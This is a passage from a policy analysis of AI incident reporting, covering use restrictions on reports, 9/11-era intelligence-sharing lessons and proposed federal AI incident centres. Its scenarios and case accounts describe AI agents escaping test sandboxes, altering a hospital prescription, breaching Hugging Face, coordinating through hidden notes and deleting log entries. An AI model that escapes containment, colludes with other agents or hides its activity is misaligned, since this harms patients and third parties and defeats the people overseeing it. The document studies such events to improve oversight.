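A use restriction on AI incident reports would let prosecutors investigate a developer however they liked, but not use what the developer had volunteered. It would protect the developer in exchange for information that the government might not get otherwise, whereas the wall protected people under surveillance, who had not chosen to tell the government anything. The public would get less in return for protecting the developer if the developer had to report the event anyway and officials could check that it had.

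The history of the wall shows that officials may withhold information even when the rules allow them to share it, but it does not show that use restrictions are a mistake. Before 2001, FBI agents who feared for their careers treated a limit on prosecutors' control as a reason to be wary of sharing information at all. Officials could easily do the same with protected AI reports. Suppose an official at a safety office reads about a near miss and suspects that a foreign intelligence service caused it. The FBI is the obvious agency to tell, but because it also enforces the law, the official may remember that the report is "not for enforcement" and say nothing.

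The risk grows if a restriction covers evidence derived from a report as well as the report itself. In 1987, for example, Congress compelled Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, to testify and promised that prosecutors would not use his testimony, directly or indirectly. The prosecutors had to avoid the testimony while millions of people watched it on television. They won convictions in 1989, but an appeals court set them aside the next year because the trial court had not made sure that the witnesses were unaffected by the testimony. Under a rule like that, prosecutors are safest if they know nothing about what a report contains, so they have good reason to wall themselves off from it.

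Lawmakers can reduce this danger by restricting how officials use a report while letting them share it. The law could state that anyone in government may share a protected report to prevent harm, and that officials who do so in good faith will not be penalized. It could also name an office that must answer questions about the rule within a day. The FBI analyst "Jane", who wrongly kept a colleague out of the search for Mihdhar, had no rule plainly stating that she could share information.

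### A near miss followed by an injury

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test through a faulty network setting and enters a hospital's pharmacy system, but changes nothing. The developer reports the near miss to a federal safety office and mentions that an engineer had raised the fault in an email two weeks earlier. The company does not fix the fault everywhere. Nine months later, another of its agents escapes through the same fault and alters a prescription at a second hospital, badly hurting a patient.

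The table shows who could use the original report under each arrangement. The use restriction covers the report but not the company's other records, and the immunity covers only the near miss.

| Person and purpose | Full use | Use restriction | Immunity for the near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety office, to warn other developers and hospitals | May use the report | May use the report | May use the report |
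| Regulator, to penalise the near miss | May use the report | Needs other evidence | Cannot penalise it |
| Regulator or prosecutor, over the injury | May use the report | Needs other evidence | May use the report |
| Patient, suing over the injury | May use the report if a court orders its release | Needs other evidence | May use the report if a court orders its release |

Immunity would protect the developer less than a use restriction would here, although it sounds more generous. It would end any case over the first event, in which nobody was hurt and the penalty would have been small. But the report could still be used in the patient's lawsuit, where much more money is at stake, to show that the company had known about the fault for nine months. A company that understood this would want immunity for later events with the same cause. Lawmakers should refuse, because the company could then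 report a danger, leave it in place, and be protected from claims by future victims.

Under the use restriction, the patient can still win. The engineer's email existed before the report, so the patient's lawyers can demand it, along with the agent's logs and any record of the decision to put off the repair. Congress took this approach in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Under that law, courts cannot admit a company's report, or documents created solely to prepare it, but the company's other records remain available. A developer under the same rule could not hide the email by attaching it to the report.

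The patient would still be at a disadvantage, because the lawyers might have to search thousands of messages for an email that the report would have led them to, and a company that keeps poor records might have nothing for them to find. Requiring developers to preserve logs and messages about every near miss they report would remove much of this disadvantage. The patient would be worse off if the restriction also covered evidence derived from the report, because the company could argue that the lawyers had learned of the email only through the report.

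Protection could also depend on whether the company fixes the fault. The developer in this example reported the fault truthfully but did not fix it. Under a rule like the one for airlines, it would have lost protection when it missed an agreed deadline for the repair, and the patient could then have used the report itself. This condition might discourage companies from reporting problems they doubt they can fix quickly, so the safety office would need the power to extend deadlines and would have to record its reasons for someone outside the office to review.

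Companies may also report for reasons that do not harm victims. Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers should receive safety information from others only if they contribute their own. In the pharmacy case, a developer that had joined such an exchange might have learned from a competitor how to find every copy of the faulty setting.

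## Who would analyse the pooled evidence and act on it

The action premise is that someone who received a correct warning would act on it in time. Several American bodies collect evidence about AI incidents or plan to, but none has both full-time analysts and the authority to assign tasks and check that people finish them. The 9/11 Commission thought the same combination was missing in 2001. It regularly asked witnesses "Who is the quarterback?", meaning who tells each player what to do.

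### The National Counterterrorism Center

By 2004 agencies were already sharing more. According to the 9/11 Commission, officials passed on practically every reported threat, however dubious, and this made coordination harder. Four units analysed terrorism, the FBI was building up its own analysts, and the government had too few experts to staff them all. The unit mainly responsible for analysis had no authority over operations.

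The Commission proposed replacing this arrangement with a National Counterterrorism Center. Its analysts would study intelligence from every source, issue warnings and tell agencies what else to collect. Its planners would decide how to handle each case, assign the work and track it until it was finished. The CIA, FBI and other agencies would still command their own people.

The Commission did not want the Center to have "great nominal authority and little real power". It therefore recommended that the Center's head have a say in choosing the officials who ran counterterrorism at the CIA, the FBI and the State Department, as well as two military commanders, and help prepare the counterterrorism budget. An agency that objected to a task could take the dispute to the National Security Council and the president.

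Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. The act made it the main organisation for analysing terrorism intelligence, except on purely domestic terrorism, and gave it a planning role. The Center could assign responsibilities to agencies but could not direct their operations. The Commission had thought the Center's head must have a say in other agencies' appointments, but Congress left this out.

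The planners' first large product was a National Implementation Plan in 2006, which gave departments and agencies more than 500 tasks. The plan set out the government's standing duties, but someone still had to manage cases like Mihdhar's from day to day. In 2010 the Project on National Security Reform, a nonprofit, found that unclear authority and resistance from departments had limited the planners' influence. The Center had also failed to pursue the evidence about Abdulmutallab before his attempted attack on Christmas Day 2009. Afterwards it set up a Pursuit Group to follow up incomplete leads and pass them to agencies that could act, which was closer to what the Commission had described.

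The years since 2004 are a poor test of the Commission's remedy because the government adopted the part about analysis but only some of the part about planning.

### The AI bodies compared

None of the bodies in the table has its own legal power to make a developer hand over more evidence or act on a warning. One of the White House task force's leaders runs the FTC, which can subpoena companies only for its own investigations. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation of an incident.

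| Body | Evidence that reaches it | Who analyses it | Who decides what to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly's AI risks council | Incidents, near misses, new capabilities and foreign intelligence | Company experts and officials, weekly | One senior White House official | Proposal |
| AI information sharing and analysis centre | Threats to AI security | The centre's staff | Each member | Planned in 2025, with no known launch |
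| White House coordination group | Software flaws that AI models find | Developers and providers of essential services | Each participant | Set up by July 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities | Members' staff | Each member | Operating |
| White House task force | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents | Not settled | Not settled | Meeting, with its reporting process still in design |
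| Channels at NIST, the NSA and the agency CISA | Control incidents and near misses | The three agencies | Each agency, within its own powers | Open, but voluntary |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Cyber threats, including attacks on AI systems | The agency CISA and its partners | Each participant | Created in 2021, with its current AI work unclear |
| US–China channel | Incidents that could affect national security | Each government | Each government | Announced in September, with no known use |

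### Easterly's council and its precedent

Easterly's proposal has the clearest answer to the Commission's question. In the op-ed that the Oman Observer reprinted, Easterly wants the council to identify "the most dangerous plausible story" behind the latest signals each week and ask what the government should do if it were true. The council would write a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in that evidence and steps to reduce the risk. One senior White House official would be accountable for what happened next, and could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the gravest risks to the president.

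Easterly also says the council would need no new statute, but without one the official's powers would be limited. The president can tell government evaluators to test a model, but a developer might refuse to hand over an unreleased one. It is also unclear whether the official could order a company to stop an internal test. Engineers without security clearances could not read the council's assessments.

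Easterly's precedent for the council is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the agency CISA set up in 2021 so that technology companies, infrastructure operators and officials could share threat information and plan defences together. In 2024 it ran exercises on AI security incidents, and in January 2025 it published a voluntary guide to sharing information about them. Easterly calls the collaborative imperfect but thinks it showed that fierce competitors will cooperate on security when the government convenes them. The council is meant to have a regular schedule and people obliged to act on its conclusions, both of which the collaborative lacked.

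Easterly led the agency, so she is not a neutral judge of the collaborative, and independent evidence is thin. In 2024 the agency's outside advisers recommended changes to the collaborative's goals and membership criteria, which suggests that its purpose was not clear enough. They reviewed how the collaborative worked, so their findings don't show how many attacks it prevented.

The agency may also be poorly placed to repeat the experiment. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described it as rebuilding after staffing cuts, with a year-long schedule for reviewing its capabilities. It is also not part of the White House task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the task force could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators without the agency.

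### The White House task force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of the reporting process. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits, but President Trump has called it only "morally binding".

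The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Stan says Michael's system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. One of the task force's three subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response. On 12 November members discussed standards for developers' reports, but EconoTimes describes no adopted rule. The government has therefore told companies to report immediately but has not settled who will study the reports.

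Clayton's position is an advantage because the director's staff could compare a company's report with secret intelligence. If Michael's process sent reports to a permanent team on that staff, the government would have much of the analytical half of the Commission's design.

At present the evidence is more likely to be scattered. Near misses can go to NIST, the NSA and CISA, while breaches go to Michael. A separate coordination group, which the White House announced in July, lets developers and providers of essential services share information about software flaws and avoid duplicating one another's work. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source models. In July 2025 the administration had called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland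 Security. Such centres collect threat reports from an industry and send warnings back to it, and banks have had one since 1999. The coordination group already does some of what the AI centre was supposed to do.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary reporting hub that would bring more of this evidence together. The hub would probably be at NIST, which works closely with companies but does not regulate them, and would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. Its staff could follow up credible reports and share them with other departments, but could not tell those departments what to do.

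In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre and notes that several research organisations want something similar. Hersman is mainly concerned with hostile states and others misusing powerful models, particularly in biology, where the government and industry have no established channel for sharing information. The argument for involving intelligence agencies is strong there, because they may know who is trying to obtain a weapon, but they have less to contribute when a company's own agent escapes from a test.

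### The Forum and the channel with China

The Frontier Model Forum's members employ the engineers who built the models, an advantage that none of the government bodies can easily match. Engineers from two member companies could compare a strange behaviour in an afternoon. But the Forum cannot require a member to produce its logs or repair a fault. The Forum warns that overly broad reporting duties could discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily.

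Incidents can also cross borders. In September 2026 the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" in talks with China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Axios reported the same month that the US had announced such a channel. A channel like this could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but only if the other government knew that the agent had escaped.

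Someone would also have to decide when to use it. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that no operational criteria existed for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. OpenAI's email about the Australian portal went to a public inbox, which is a small example of what happens without an agreed contact and a rule for using it.

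### The Hugging Face breach

None of these designs would have prevented the intrusion of 11 to 13 July unless OpenAI had reported something beforehand. OpenAI's best opportunity to report was on 5 July, when its responders found an intruder in an internal service, a breach in the ordinary sense.

If Michael's process had existed and covered breaches inside a company, the government could have learned of this breach six days before the attack. A good analyst would have asked who the intruder was and what it had been doing. Those questions might have led OpenAI's leaders to the agents' message board. The analyst could then have advised OpenAI not to resume its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the company would have been free to ignore the advice.

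The White House coordination group would probably have learned about the flaw in JFrog's software, but not the more important fact that a group of agents had found and used it. OpenAI reported the flaw on 6 July, and the coordination group is supposed to circulate this kind of information. Other companies could have repaired their copies of the software without learning about the agents.

After Hugging Face disclosed the breach on Thursday 16 July, the problem was to find out whose agents were responsible. The companies matched their evidence the following Monday. If Easterly's council had met on the Friday, it could have asked OpenAI to check its logs three days earlier, but a council that met on Tuesdays or Wednesdays would have been too late to help. Hugging Face would also have needed an invitation, because Easterly's proposal mentions only frontier labs and officials.

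A permanent centre with someone on duty could have acted on the Thursday. It would have asked Hugging Face for server names, account names and stolen credentials, then asked every developer running cybersecurity tests to search for them. This depends more on having a list of people to call than on sophisticated analysis. If Hugging Face had already noticed the name of OpenAI's server, one call might have been enough.

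Law enforcement already had Hugging Face's report, but the usual job of police is to find an offender. As Fischer and Presta explain, the main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, and when an AI system acts by itself there may be no clear culprit. So police had less reason than a safety centre would have to ask AI companies whether one of their tests had gone wrong.

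### Three near misses that look trivial

Suppose three developers use the same testing software from an outside supplier. At the first, an agent downloads a file from the internet during a test that should be offline, and staff blame a network setting. At the second, agents leave notes for one another in temporary storage, which staff consider odd but harmless. At the third, a minute of log entries disappears, and staff blame a full disk.

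Together, the three events suggest the software may let agents escape, coordinate and hide what they are doing. OpenAI's agents did versions of each of these things in July. The reports might also be unrelated, so somebody would need to test the software.

The analyst first has to find the three related reports, which would be much easier if the form had a standard line for naming the testing software. If six developers each filed 40 near misses in a month, there would be 240 reports and about 2.3 million ways to choose three of them. If every report named the software, and the developers used 20 products about equally, the analyst could examine about 12 reports for each product, which contain only about 220 possible sets of three.

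Easterly's council would probably never hear about these events, because staff at each company had already explained them away. Technical leaders would probably use a weekly meeting for more striking problems. If the reports did reach the council, its habit of looking for the most dangerous plausible story would help, and the accountable official could order a government test of the software. But the same habit would also link unrelated reports into alarming stories, so the council would need full-time analysts to reject most of them beforehand.

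The federal arrangements being built might send the download to Michael as a breach, and the notes and missing log entries to the other three agencies as near misses. Nobody would see the pattern unless the offices compared their reports. Hoefer expects a body of reports to show which failures recur and whether certain behaviours occur together, but someone would need all the reports and time to study them.

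The Forum could do well if all three developers were members. Their engineers might recognise the shared software within hours and stop using it. But developers outside the Forum might hear nothing, and a member could decide its own tests were too urgent to interrupt.

A joint centre on the Commission's model would collect the three reports, ask for the surrounding logs and have CAISI, the government's evaluator, test the software. If the test confirmed the fault, the centre would ask the supplier to repair it, warn every customer and have developers search their old logs for the same pattern. One person would keep the case open until everybody had answered. This design is the best for near misses because it does not depend on anyone recognising the danger from a single report.

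An AI incident centre would need more authority than the National Counterterrorism Center that the Commission proposed. That body was to assign work to government agencies, and the president could settle their objections. AI developers and their suppliers are private companies, so an AI centre could ask for their help under a voluntary agreement, but it would need a law to demand logs or suspend a test when a company refused.

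### Objections to one central body

The Commission warned that the Center might "concentrate too much power in one place", which it called the Center's "most serious disadvantage". It therefore wanted the Center to plan operations without carrying them out, and to leave policy to the president and the National Security Council. The Senate would confirm the Center's head, who would testify to Congress, and a law or executive order would define the limits of the job.

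Easterly's White House official would be subject to fewer of these checks. The Commission noted that White House staff were constitutionally insulated from the usual oversight, and that their direct involvement in operations had caused problems in the 1980s. It also feared that dealing with daily threats would leave them too little time to advise the president on larger questions. An official who received weekly AI assessments could have the same difficulty. A Senate-confirmed official outside the White House could run the centre and take only unresolved disputes to the president.

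Theft is another risk, because a collection of unrepaired faults from six developers would be more useful to a spy or criminal than one company's records. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that held security information about chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data, but the breach shows that a security agency can itself be a target. An AI centre could reduce the risk by keeping a short index of incidents and leaving the full logs with developers. Analysts would then work more slowly, and a developer might lose or alter a log before they asked for it.

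The companies could also gain too much influence over a centre that relied on them for evidence and expertise. Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Large developers might use such a body, or a seat on Easterly's council, to shift attention from the dangers of their own models to those of open-weight or Chinese models. Including smaller developers, victims and independent evaluators would help, as would letting the centre's staff choose which cases to examine.

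Political misuse is harder to prevent, because an official with the power to act quickly on a real danger can also use it against a company the government dislikes. On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman says the government's approach seemed punitive and arbitrary, and thinks it damaged trust between officials and AI companies.

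The June order is evidence that the American government can act forcefully on an AI warning. But it also gives developers a reason to withhold the next one, since a report about a jailbreak could cost them weeks of sales. Hersman proposes more routine contact between the government and developers before the next crisis, so that both have the same facts. That would help with honest disagreements, but it would not stop an official from using a report as a pretext. A law could require the government to give written reasons for an order and let a court review it within days, with the order staying in force during the review if the danger was immediate.
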